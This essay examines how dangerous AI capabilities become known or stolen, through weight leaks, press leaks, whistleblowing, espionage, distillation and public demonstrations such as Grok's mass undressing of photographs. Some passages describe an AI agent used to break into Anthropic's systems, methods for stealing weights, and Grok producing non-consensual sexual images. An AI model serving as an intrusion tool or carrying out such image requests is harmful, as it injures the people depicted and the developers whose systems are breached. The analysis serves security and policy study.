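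Companies usually protect model weights better than staff conversations about them. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a brief news summary, describes how outside researchers used an AI agent to get into some of Anthropic's internal systems in October 2026. They reached meeting notes and Slack messages, but Anthropic said they did not reach source code or weights. The company's monitoring had detected some of the activity before the researchers reported it. Staff messages can easily reveal that a capability exists and how strong it is, even if the model itself stays secure.

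### When the weights leak

The best-known leak of a model came from people who had permission to have it. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta had already described the models and their test results in a paper, so the leak itself revealed little about them, but it let anyone with a fast connection download a copy and test what else the models could do.

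Meta asked websites to remove the files, but copies were already circulating. By mid-March, a volunteer programmer had written software that ran the smaller versions on an ordinary laptop. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta about the leak and warned of fraud and malware. The models were weak by present standards and no disaster followed, but that is little evidence of what would happen if a model like Mythos leaked in the same way.

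A smaller case followed in January 2024, when a model from the French company Mistral appeared online without the company's approval. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked it. As with LLaMA, the company had given the weights to outsiders and relied on their discretion. Anthropic's partners, by contrast, used Mythos on servers that Anthropic or its suppliers controlled, so Anthropic could still cut off an intruder. In the timing model, leaked weights reduce *g* to the time needed to download a file and find a computer that can run it, and the developer cannot raise it again.

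### Q*, Strawberry and the press

Insiders leak news of a capability more often than they leak a model's weights. On 22 November 2023, five days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal. They had warned of a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Reuters had not seen the letter and relied on two people familiar with it. One source linked the concern to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), in which a model with a great deal of computing power had solved certain mathematical problems. The problems were only at the level of schoolchildren, but solving them had made researchers optimistic about what would come next.

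Some of this remains in dispute, since a person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board never received such a letter. But OpenAI acknowledged the project in a message to staff, according to Reuters, and Altman, by then back in his post, called the story an "unfortunate leak" in an interview with The Verge a week later.

In July 2024 Reuters reported that it had seen an internal OpenAI document about a project called Strawberry, which a source identified as the former Q*. OpenAI wanted its models to plan ahead and search the internet on their own to carry out what it called "deep research". Reuters also reported that Strawberry involved a special kind of post-training, the stage at which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text. One source compared it to the Self-Taught Reasoner, a technique that Stanford researchers had published in 2022.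 In that technique, a model learns from its own successful chains of reasoning. The document did not explain how Strawberry worked, and Reuters reported that OpenAI kept those details closely guarded even inside the company.

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first version of the resulting model, on 12 September 2024. This was 295 days after the Q* report and 62 days after the Strawberry report, so rivals had that long to use each leak before the release.

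Readers of the two leaks learned that OpenAI believed in training models to reason at length, and that it still did more than seven months later. This could have helped a rival decide where to invest. The leaks were an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, because they showed which of many published ideas the leading company thought worth pursuing. Neither leak explained how to do the training. In May 2023, OpenAI had published research on training models to check each step of a mathematical argument, and a competent laboratory could have learned more from that paper than from the news.

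The name Q* may have misled people. It suggested a combination of two known techniques, Q-learning and the search method A*. In a widely read post two days after the first Reuters report, the researcher Nathan Lambert guessed that the project combined a search through many lines of reasoning with a second model that scored each step. When the Chinese company DeepSeek described its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it listed both approaches among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek may have tried them independently of the rumours, since both were already in the research literature. But a rival who followed the rumours would have spent time on methods that did not work for DeepSeek.

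No rival released a comparable general reasoning model before o1-preview. DeepSeek released a preview of its own 69 days later, and in its R1 paper it credited o1 with introducing the approach. This suggests, though only weakly, that rivals learned more from the product than from the leaks. A company has no reason to credit a rumour, and 69 days is so short that DeepSeek had probably started before o1 appeared, perhaps encouraged by the leaks.

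The leaks gave defenders even less information. When OpenAI released o1-preview, it disclosed that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and rated this risk "medium". Neither Reuters report had mentioned biology. A biosecurity official who read in November 2023 about a threat to humanity would not have known which defences to strengthen.

### Reports to an authority

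An insider who thinks a company is hiding a danger can also report it to an authority. Ideally, the people who can act learn of the capability without attackers finding out. Several laws now protect such reports, though their conditions differ.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage, for example through help with a biological weapon. The largest companies must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the firm, and must update them monthly on what has happened.

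The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of many kinds of EU law. The AI Act extended this protection to people who report breaches of the act itself, from 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025.

US federal law offers narrower protection. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, people are immune from liability if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, to protect contractors as well as employees and to cover reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

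| Law | Whom it protects | Who may receive the report | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | The report is exempt from public-records requests, but officials may pass it to other authorities |
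| EU Whistleblower Directive with the AI Act | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | The employer, national authorities and EU bodies; the public in limited cases | The reporter's identity, with narrow exceptions; authorities may use trade secrets only as far as the follow-up requires |
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Any individual | Government officials and lawyers | The disclosure itself must be in confidence, and court filings under seal |

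On paper, a report to an authority should not alert attackers to anything. SB 53 requires California officials to weigh public safety, cybersecurity and trade secrets before they pass a report on. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymous, aggregated summary of employees' reports each year. These legal duties do not stop a spy or a careless official. The more agencies receive a report, the more Lindner's remark applies to them too.

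The protected routes also leave out some relevant people and dangers. SB 53's special protection does not cover contractors, although firms like the one in the Discord case evaluate unreleased models. It also excludes most of a company's own engineers, who must rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law mainly covers reports of illegal conduct, but a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken the law. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2024 open letter from current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was insufficient for this reason. SB 53 partly addresses the complaint by covering some dangers as well as violations.

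Reporting to an authority can also be too slow. Under the EU directive, an authority has three months, or six in justified cases, to tell the person who made the report what it has done. In the worked example, the defenders had only three months to prepare. The recipient of a report may also be unable to fix the problem. An attorney general can investigate a company, but somebody still has to tell the software maintainers or the firms that screen DNA orders.

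The directive protects people who go public after an authority has failed to take appropriate action in time, or who reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger. SB 53 has no such provision for disclosures to the press, so an employee in California who takes a secret to a newspaper risks dismissal and a lawsuit, even if the authority has not acted on an earlier report.

### When a leak helps defenders

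The best argument for a leak is that a company chooses whom to warn, and may choose badly. It knows its large customers and partners, but it may not know who maintains a small piece of free software that thousands of hospitals depend on. It may also delay a warning to protect a launch date or avoid a regulator. Press reports reach people whom nobody thought to warn, and let them ask questions. Landymore, citing the New York Times, reported that EU leaders met Anthropic at least three times in the weeks after it announced Mythos, although the EU had no access to the model. They could press for information only because they knew about the model.

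Someone who leaks to the press cannot control which readers act on the information. An attacker with money and skill can start work on the day the article appears, while a water utility may need months to find the staff to respond. Press leaks also tend to favour what is newsworthy over what is useful. The Q* story, for example, linked a model that could do school mathematics to a threat to humanity. Defenders who prepare for several such stories and find no real threat may ignore the next one.

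As in the timing model, a public leak also does less good once the company has warned the right defenders. In the Mythos case, Anthropic already planned to brief them and the news came out 12 days early, so neither attackers nor defenders had much to gain.

The content of a leak matters too. O'Brien and colleagues advise leaving training techniques out of reports to defenders, and that advice also applies to an insider who talks to a journalist. The 2024 open letter similarly accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that they should first go to a board, a regulator or an independent expert body if an adequate anonymous process existed. It called for protection for employees who went public when such processes had failed.

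Leaks also change how companies treat their own staff. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that during the development of o1, OpenAI employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared offices. Such rules reduce the number of people who can leak a secret, by mistake or on purpose, but also the number who could notice a danger and report it. Employees who don't know about a model are unlikely to use a legal right to warn the attorney general about it.

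## Espionage against AI companies

A spy's employer, unlike a newspaper that receives a leak, has strong reason to keep quiet, because a company that knew of the spying would cut off access and perhaps warn others. One attacker therefore gets a head start while most defenders carry on as before.

Defenders can recover the lost time if someone catches the spy early enough, but this depends heavily on what the spy took. In the worked example, a spy's report left most defenders ten days late. If the developer had discovered the spying and warned everyone by day 50, those defenders would have finished in time. If the spy had copied the model, they would have finished far too late even if the developer had discovered the spying immediately.

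### Overheard talk

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), someone had hidden it in toilet paper, and OpenAI determined that it had been there since about 28 September. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken conversations, a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal story.

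The complaint alleges that Alfozan had no authority to take part in meetings in the room. The meetings often covered proprietary research and product plans, as well as unpublished information about OpenAI's technical progress, capabilities and dealings with governments. An eavesdropper there could learn that a capability exists, roughly how strong it is and when the company plans to release it. Executives are less likely to explain in a meeting how to train the model.

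Government officials also attended meetings in the room, according to Newsday's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). If a developer used such a room to warn officials about a dangerous model, an eavesdropper would hear the warning at the same time. In the worked example, the developer tells the first defenders on day 10. The eavesdropper could attack from day 130, 20 days sooner than if nothing had leaked. The first group's margin would fall from 50 days to 30, and everyone else would be 20 days late.

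The prosecutors' later filings describe more than one device. Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September, according to a CNBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that at least one recording involved representatives of a foreign government and that Alfozan had sorted AI-generated transcripts by date and content. Prosecutors also allege that he photographed confidential files and uploaded files to Dropbox (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026).

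OpenAI found the device within about two days of its installation, but if prosecutors are right, the recording had begun weeks earlier and may have lasted a month. Prosecutors say many of the recordings contain possible trade secrets, though these may have nothing to do with a dangerous capability. Constantin (2026) reported in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* that, according to OpenAI, nobody took model weights, source code or customer data.

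Prosecutors have not alleged that a foreign government directed Alfozan, and by mid-October they had not said what he wanted the recordings for. They point to his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture in the kingdom. They also say that a Saudi military official booked the flight on which Alfozan's wife and son left the country after his arrest. His lawyers reply that the official is a relative by marriage and that the family had planned to spend Alfozan's paternity leave in Saudi Arabia.

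On 24 November the magistrate judge, Alex Tse, agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors answered that their investigation was unfinished, and the next day they asked the court to revoke his release. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

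The trial may not settle whether this was espionage, because the charge does not require prosecutors to prove intent to pass the results to a rival or a state. Without that intent, secret recording does not count as espionage. US officials have still presented the case as a matter of national security. In the Justice Department's announcement, the director of national intelligence spoke of protecting American technology from foreign threats.

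### Internal messages

A thief with access to staff messages can search years of discussion for a particular subject, whereas a microphone records only what people happen to mention. Messages also record failed experiments, which companies seldom publish, and knowing about them could save a rival from repeating them.

In July 2024, Cade Metz of the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker copied details of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. The stolen details could reveal that a capability existed and part of how it was achieved, though Metz did not report that they included anything dangerous.

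OpenAI's executives told staff about the intrusion at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not tell the public or the FBI because they believed the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the intrusion about 15 months after staff did.

The executives' reasoning is incomplete because a private individual can sell what he has taken, and a company may be wrong about who he is. Whether customers' data was taken also has little to do with whether the stolen discussions would help someone build a dangerous model. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo to the board saying that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him. He said the memo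 was part of the reason, which the company denied.

In this case, only defenders outside the company were unaware of the theft. OpenAI could secure its forum, but a government agency that might have searched for the stolen material abroad had no reason to do so. Staff messages still seem easier to reach than models, as the October 2026 intrusion into Anthropic's systems also suggests.

### Documents and code

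Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files between May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal account. The files described Google's specialised AI chips, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the system that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training and running models. During this time he was in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he then founded his own AI company in China. Google discovered the copying in December 2023, about 19 months after it began.

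In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage is trade secret theft committed with the intent or knowledge that it will benefit a foreign government or its agents. Prosecutors relied partly on his application to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government, in which he said he wanted to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. The trial judge has since reportedly dismissed the economic espionage counts, and an appeal has followed. If the dismissal stands, the case will be one of theft for private business plans, with no proven benefit to a state.

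The files explained how to build and run the systems a company uses to train large models of any kind, but none of them contained a dangerous capability. A recipient would still need to make or buy the chips, write much of the software and train a model. In the timing model, having the files shortens *g*, the time attackers need to get access by their own efforts, but perhaps by only a small part of several years. The files could also stay useful for a long time, because they would help with every model the recipient trained afterwards.

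Code for a particular training run would be more directly useful. Someone with the code, the data and enough computing power could repeat the run without the months of trial and error that preceded it.

### Stealing the model

A model's weights are the most valuable thing a spy can take, because they contain the result of its training and a thief needs only computers to run them. They are also easy to carry. The published weights of DeepSeek's R1 take up about 700 gigabytes, which fits on a small external drive. No company or government has publicly confirmed that a foreign state stole the weights of a leading unreleased model.

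*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, sets out the standard framework for judging the danger of weight theft. It lists 38 ways to attack a company that holds model weights, grouped into nine classes. Some are familiar from ordinary hacking, such as stealing passwords and exploiting software flaws. Others involve compromising suppliers, physically entering a building, or bribing or threatening employees. The report also defines five kinds of attacker and five security levels, each of which should stop the corresponding attacker and all weaker ones.

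| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
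| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The last column helps explain why theft is attractive. Training a leading model costs far more than $10 million, so a state that can steal one with a standard operation saves time and most of the money.

Nevo and colleagues recommended that companies keep all copies of the weights in a few closely watched systems, give far fewer people access to them, and plan for insiders who turn against the company. They judged that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would take years of work and help from governments.

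A company can gain time against an intruder who is already inside by limiting how fast data can leave the system that holds the model weights. The time needed to copy the weights is then the file size divided by that rate. At one megabyte per second, copying 700 gigabytes takes about eight days. At a tenth of that speed it takes 81 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice. The limit does not stop someone from physically carrying out a drive that contains the weights.

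Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in May 2025, when it introduced a stricter security standard, ASL-3, with the model Claude Opus 4. It said the standard should protect the weights from criminal groups, corporate spies and most other attackers, but did not cover sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted the company. This corresponds roughly to RAND's SL3, except that SL3 includes insiders whom ASL-3 leaves out. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends RAND's levels for models with particular capabilities, but does not state which level the company has reached.

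Outside forecasters gave a lower estimate. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues placed their fictional leading US company at SL2 in early 2026, working towards SL3, with defence against states "barely on the horizon". They meant its security to be typical of a real leading company.

These are companies' own descriptions and outsiders' guesses, which are weaker evidence than an audit, but they agree that espionage by a determined state would probably have succeeded against a leading company in 2025. A Discord group's unauthorised use of Mythos in April 2026 makes it hard to believe that access controls improved much in the following year, although the group used the model on someone else's servers and never had the weights.

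The framework also offers little protection against hidden microphones. A company could secure its weights at SL4 and still discuss them in a room where an employee has hidden a recorder. Hundreds of people know that a capability exists and have to talk about it to do their work, so a state can probably learn of the capability long before it can steal the model.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a company copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into anything. It sends a large number of questions to the model, called the teacher, and collects the answers. It then adjusts the parameters θ of its own model, the student, to make those answers as likely as possible. For questions *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and the teacher's answers *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training tries to maximise

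Σ log *p*_θ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

where *p*_θ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) is the probability that the student gives the teacher's answer to question *i*.

Training a model on another model's outputs can work very well. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek describes training a smaller model from the Qwen family on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. The smaller model then solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error instead solved 47%.

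Whether distillation counts as espionage is debatable. Developers sell access to their models' answers, so a customer who saves them has not taken anything the company meant to keep secret. However, the large companies' terms forbid using the answers to train a competing model, so a firm that wants to do it anyway has to act covertly, under a false identity.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said the campaigns concentrated on Claude's strengths in reasoning, coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic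 to that model within 24 hours.

US officials made the accusation more general in September 2026. Law enforcement and intelligence officials alleged that Chinese companies had copied American laboratories' intellectual property through "distillation activities at an industrial scale", according to iTnews' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026).

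DeepSeek had already answered a similar accusation from OpenAI. In material published with the *Nature* version of its R1 paper in September 2025, it denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models. That reply concerned an earlier model and OpenAI's product, so it does not address Anthropic's figures.

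Those figures are detailed, but they come from a competitor that also campaigns for tighter export controls on chips for China. They count exchanges, which is a poor guide to how much the companies' models improved. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of examples it used in its own distillation experiment. The case against MiniMax is much stronger because it had almost 90 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek.

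For dangerous capabilities, the subjects of the questions matter as well as their number. Anthropic did not report that the three companies had tried to copy Claude's ability to attack computer systems. But Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general gains in coding and reasoning, two of the skills the campaigns targeted. A company could therefore copy part of a dangerous ability without asking about hacking.

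Distillation does not reveal a secret model, because the copier must already be able to use the model. It mainly affects access, because the model's developer has no control over a distilled copy that another company has trained. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all published weights. If they publish a distilled model, this brings forward *o*, the date when an equivalent becomes available to everyone.

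A distiller leaves records on the developer's own servers, unlike someone who listens to a meeting. Anthropic said it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, which gave Anthropic time to respond. This advantage could shrink if copying needed fewer questions. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, October 2026) described a flaw in how OpenAI's systems compact long conversations. The security firm Xint said it had used the flaw to move reasoning traces, the working a model produces before its answer, from one model to another. A student model can learn more from the working than from the answer alone, so this could make distillation cheaper.

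### Spies who were not caught

The known cases are a poor sample of AI espionage because each was discovered through a mistake or by luck. Ding put Google's secrets in an account on Google's own cloud service. Security cameras filmed Alfozan near the conference room where OpenAI found the recorder. A professional intelligence service would probably avoid both mistakes.

If companies catch a share *q* of all spying operations and *k* cases are known, the expected total is about *k*/*q*. Three known cases would suggest six operations if companies caught half of them, and 60 if they caught one in 20. Nobody knows *q*, and it is almost certainly lower for the most skilled spies, so the formula mainly shows how uncertain the total is. It also assumes that every known case was espionage, which is uncertain for at least two of the three.

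This uncertainty doesn't justify assuming that every secret has been stolen. The developer of a strong Chinese model may have trained it well or distilled an American one, but someone who believes that China already has every American model could take it as proof of theft. A better test would be whether a rival's model shares unusual errors or internal details with one that was never released. This test would be hard to apply if a state kept the stolen model for its own hackers.

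A conviction can establish what somebody took, but a court seldom needs to find out whether the recipient understood the material or used it. Prosecutors have not alleged in any of the cases above that an attacker obtained a dangerous AI capability. The time that espionage saves a recipient is therefore easier to study in an older case, in which the recipient's programme is now well documented.

### How much time Soviet atomic spies saved

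The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States. The bomb's design closely followed that of the American plutonium bomb, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs had described to Soviet intelligence in 1945 while he worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon. The American authorities understood what they had lost only after the Soviet Union had used it. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, five months after the test, and another spy at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall, was not publicly identified until the mid-1990s.

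Estimates of the time saved differ:

- The US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded in 1951 that the spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months.
- David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), which drew on newly available Soviet sources, put the gain at one to two years.
- John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr, historians of Soviet espionage, have written of several years.
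- Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, is more sceptical and stresses that the supply of uranium did more than design information to set the pace.

They disagree mainly about what would have happened without the spies. A country needs both a working design and enough plutonium, so it gets a bomb on the later of two dates:

max(design ready, plutonium ready)

If the plutonium would have been ready in 1949 anyway, the stolen design saved time only if Soviet physicists would have finished their own design after 1949. If they would have finished it in 1951, for example, the spies saved two years.

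There is good evidence for the later date. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design that weighed about half as much as the first and was roughly twice as powerful, so it could probably have had a bomb by then without the American design. But the physicists had spent years copying the American design, because their political superiors wanted the version that was known to work. Without that task they might have finished their own design sooner, though what they learned from the copy may have helped them design their own.

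The date for the plutonium is also uncertain. Soviet intelligence supplied information on reactors and on ways to produce bomb material as well, which may have saved the programme from expensive mistakes. But the programme also needed uranium. Yulii Khariton, the chief weapon designer, recalled that Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, told him that uranium captured in Germany in 1945 had saved about a year. Holloway's lower estimate of the time saved by all the spying is also about a year.

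Information also took time to check. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who ran the Soviet project, feared that the reports might be disinformation, and only a few scientists were allowed to see them. The others repeated much of the work, and their superiors used the stolen results to check it. Some historians think this took nearly as long as original research would have, and so conclude that espionage saved little time. The spies' contribution is also hard to separate from that of the Smyth Report, the official account of the American project that the US government published in August 1945.

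Computing power plays much the same part in AI as uranium does in building a bomb. A state that steals only training methods still needs enough chips to use them, and if a shortage of chips is holding it back, the methods may save it little time. It can, however, check stolen methods more quickly than Soviet physicists could check a bomb design, by trying them on a small model first. The comparison with uranium doesn't hold when spies take a model's weights, because they then have the finished product. Fuchs could describe a bomb to his courier but could not hand over the plutonium. A thief who has the weights also needs far fewer chips to run the model than its developer needed to train it.

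## Public demonstrations of deployed models

A customer of a deployed model may be the first to find a dangerous ability in it, without any leak or espionage. The customer posts the result, other people copy it, some of them do harm, and eventually the developer restricts the feature. The sequence can stop early if nobody finds a harmful use or if the developer prefers to keep the feature.

### Why a post leaves so little time

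In the worked example, defenders needed 90 days. Those who first heard of a deployed model's ability from a post were the full 90 days late, because attackers already had access to the model and had only been unaware of the ability.

Readers of a post demonstrating a dangerous capability can often learn how to reproduce it too, because the post typically includes the request beside the answer, and anyone with an account can type the same words.

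Customers who discover a dangerous capability have also made no promise to keep it secret. Employees and contractors sign confidentiality agreements, and security researchers who report a software flaw usually agree to wait for a fix before publishing it. Customers may not realise that the capability is dangerous, or know that some developers accept reports from outsiders. They may also earn money by posting about it. The Quint, an Indian news site, points out that paying subscribers of the social network X expect payouts for posts that attract attention.

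One discreet finder would not help much, because other users will come across the same thing. If *k* users a day find the ability independently, and each of them posts about it with probability *s*, the average wait for the first post is about

1 / (*k* × *s*) days

If ten people a day discover the capability and one in five of them posts about it, it stays secret for half a day on average. These figures are invented, but a popular model has millions of users, so the number who discover the capability each day, *k*, can be large.

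The worked example assumed that access stays open after the post. If the developer closes it again, the damage depends on how many days after the post that happens and how much people misuse the model each day.

### How developers miss an ability

In June 2020 OpenAI began to let selected companies and researchers use GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word in a text, and then invited people from a waiting list. In July, according to Business Insider, the entrepreneur Sharif Shameem posted a tool that used GPT-3 to write the code for a web page from a description such as "the google logo, a search box, and 2 lightgrey buttons". According to a reader's post on a programmers' site, *If any of you are on Twitter and following the tech trends*, Shameem wrote on 17 July that he had made a working app in the same way and was "still in awe". Dynamically Typed's round-up of early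 experiments, *One month in, GPT-3-powered OpenAI API demos take the web by storm*, lists a large group of projects that generated code. The writer Gwern counted Shameem's discovery among the more perplexing ones.

In its paper on GPT-3, published that May, OpenAI had tested the model on translation, arithmetic and writing news articles, among many other things, but not on programming. The company had not set out to train a model that could program, but GPT-3 had learned from many web pages, some of which contained code.

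The posts proved that GPT-3 could write code, but they were a poor guide to how well it could do so. In 2021 OpenAI published a paper on Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on code. Codex solved 28.8% of a new set of 164 programming problems, and GPT-3 solved none. The problems differed from Shameem's web pages, so GPT-3's score does not contradict his demonstration. But people post their successes, so a reader of the posts in July 2020 could easily have thought GPT-3 was much better at programming than it was.

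Testers look for abilities they have already thought of, and they make far fewer attempts than the public will. Suppose an ability shows up in one request out of 100,000. A team that tries 10,000 varied requests has about a 10% chance of seeing it before release. If a million users then make one request each, someone will almost certainly see it.

Some abilities come from combining a model with the tools in a product. A model that can describe a photo becomes better at working out where the photo was taken once it can also enlarge details and search the web. If the developer tests the model before adding such tools, the tests will not cover the combination.

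At other times the developer has heard of the danger but does too little about it. *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualised photos* (Vicens and Satter, 2026) quotes an expert who said he had warned that xAI's chatbot was "a nudification tool waiting to be weaponised". EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three reports had assessed Grok. She also cites press reports that the team responsible for preventing major harms from Grok had only two or three members for most of 2025.

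### Grok and the undressing of photographs

Users of X can address Grok's public account in a reply to any post, and its answer appears in the same thread. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis.

Researchers have measured this photo-editing case better than any other of its kind, because both the requests and the results were public. However, photo editing has little to do with defence, and a faked picture does far less damage than an attack on a power grid.

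*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes four steps once needed to make and publish a fake sexual image of a real person: finding a suitable tool, obtaining a photograph, generating the picture in private and publishing it somewhere else. On X, a user could do all four with a single reply. The request appeared above the picture in the thread, so each misuse also showed other users what the model could do and how to ask for it.

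| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 December 2025 | Grok carries out the earliest recent request of this kind that The Quint could find |
| 27 December | Such requests increase |
| 29 December | X introduces one-click image editing |
| 31 December | Elon Musk posts a Grok picture of himself in a bikini |
| 2 January 2026 | Requests peak at 199,612, by a count that the Guardian reported |
| 8 January | X limits Grok's image creation to paying users |
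| 14 January | X bars Grok's account from putting real people in revealing clothing |

The best count of the pictures comes from the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), which used data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many.

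To estimate how many images were sexual, the reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January. One model picked out images containing women, and the other classified images as sexual or not. People then checked a selection. The reporters conservatively estimated that 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, produced a higher estimate. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made in the 11 days from 29 December. With the help of an AI tool, it classed 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That is 65% of the sample, which implies about 3.0 million sexualised images in total. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of people who were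 probably children, which suggests about 23,000 overall.

Sampling error is small in a sample this large, with a 95% margin of about 30,000 images on the total of 3.0 million and roughly 4,600 on the figure for children. The definitions matter much more. CCDH counted realistic pictures of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, and it did not look at the requests, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. CCDH's total therefore includes images of people Grok invented from a written description and of users who asked for a bikini picture of themselves. Nobody knows how many of the 3.0 million images showed a real person who had not agreed.

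Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a separate count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who examined Grok's posts over 24 hours in early January. She found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, or some 160,000 a day. This is similar in scale to the New York Times estimate, which works out at 200,000 a day for women alone.

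### The new feature or Musk's posts?

One-click editing arrived only two days before Musk's posts, so comparing the weeks before and after cannot show which caused the surge. Conger and colleagues' nine-day baseline includes two days with the new feature. A new feature also takes time to reach users and be noticed, so its effect could easily have appeared on the day Musk posted. In addition, 31 December was a holiday in much of the world, when many people had new photographs to share and time to spare.

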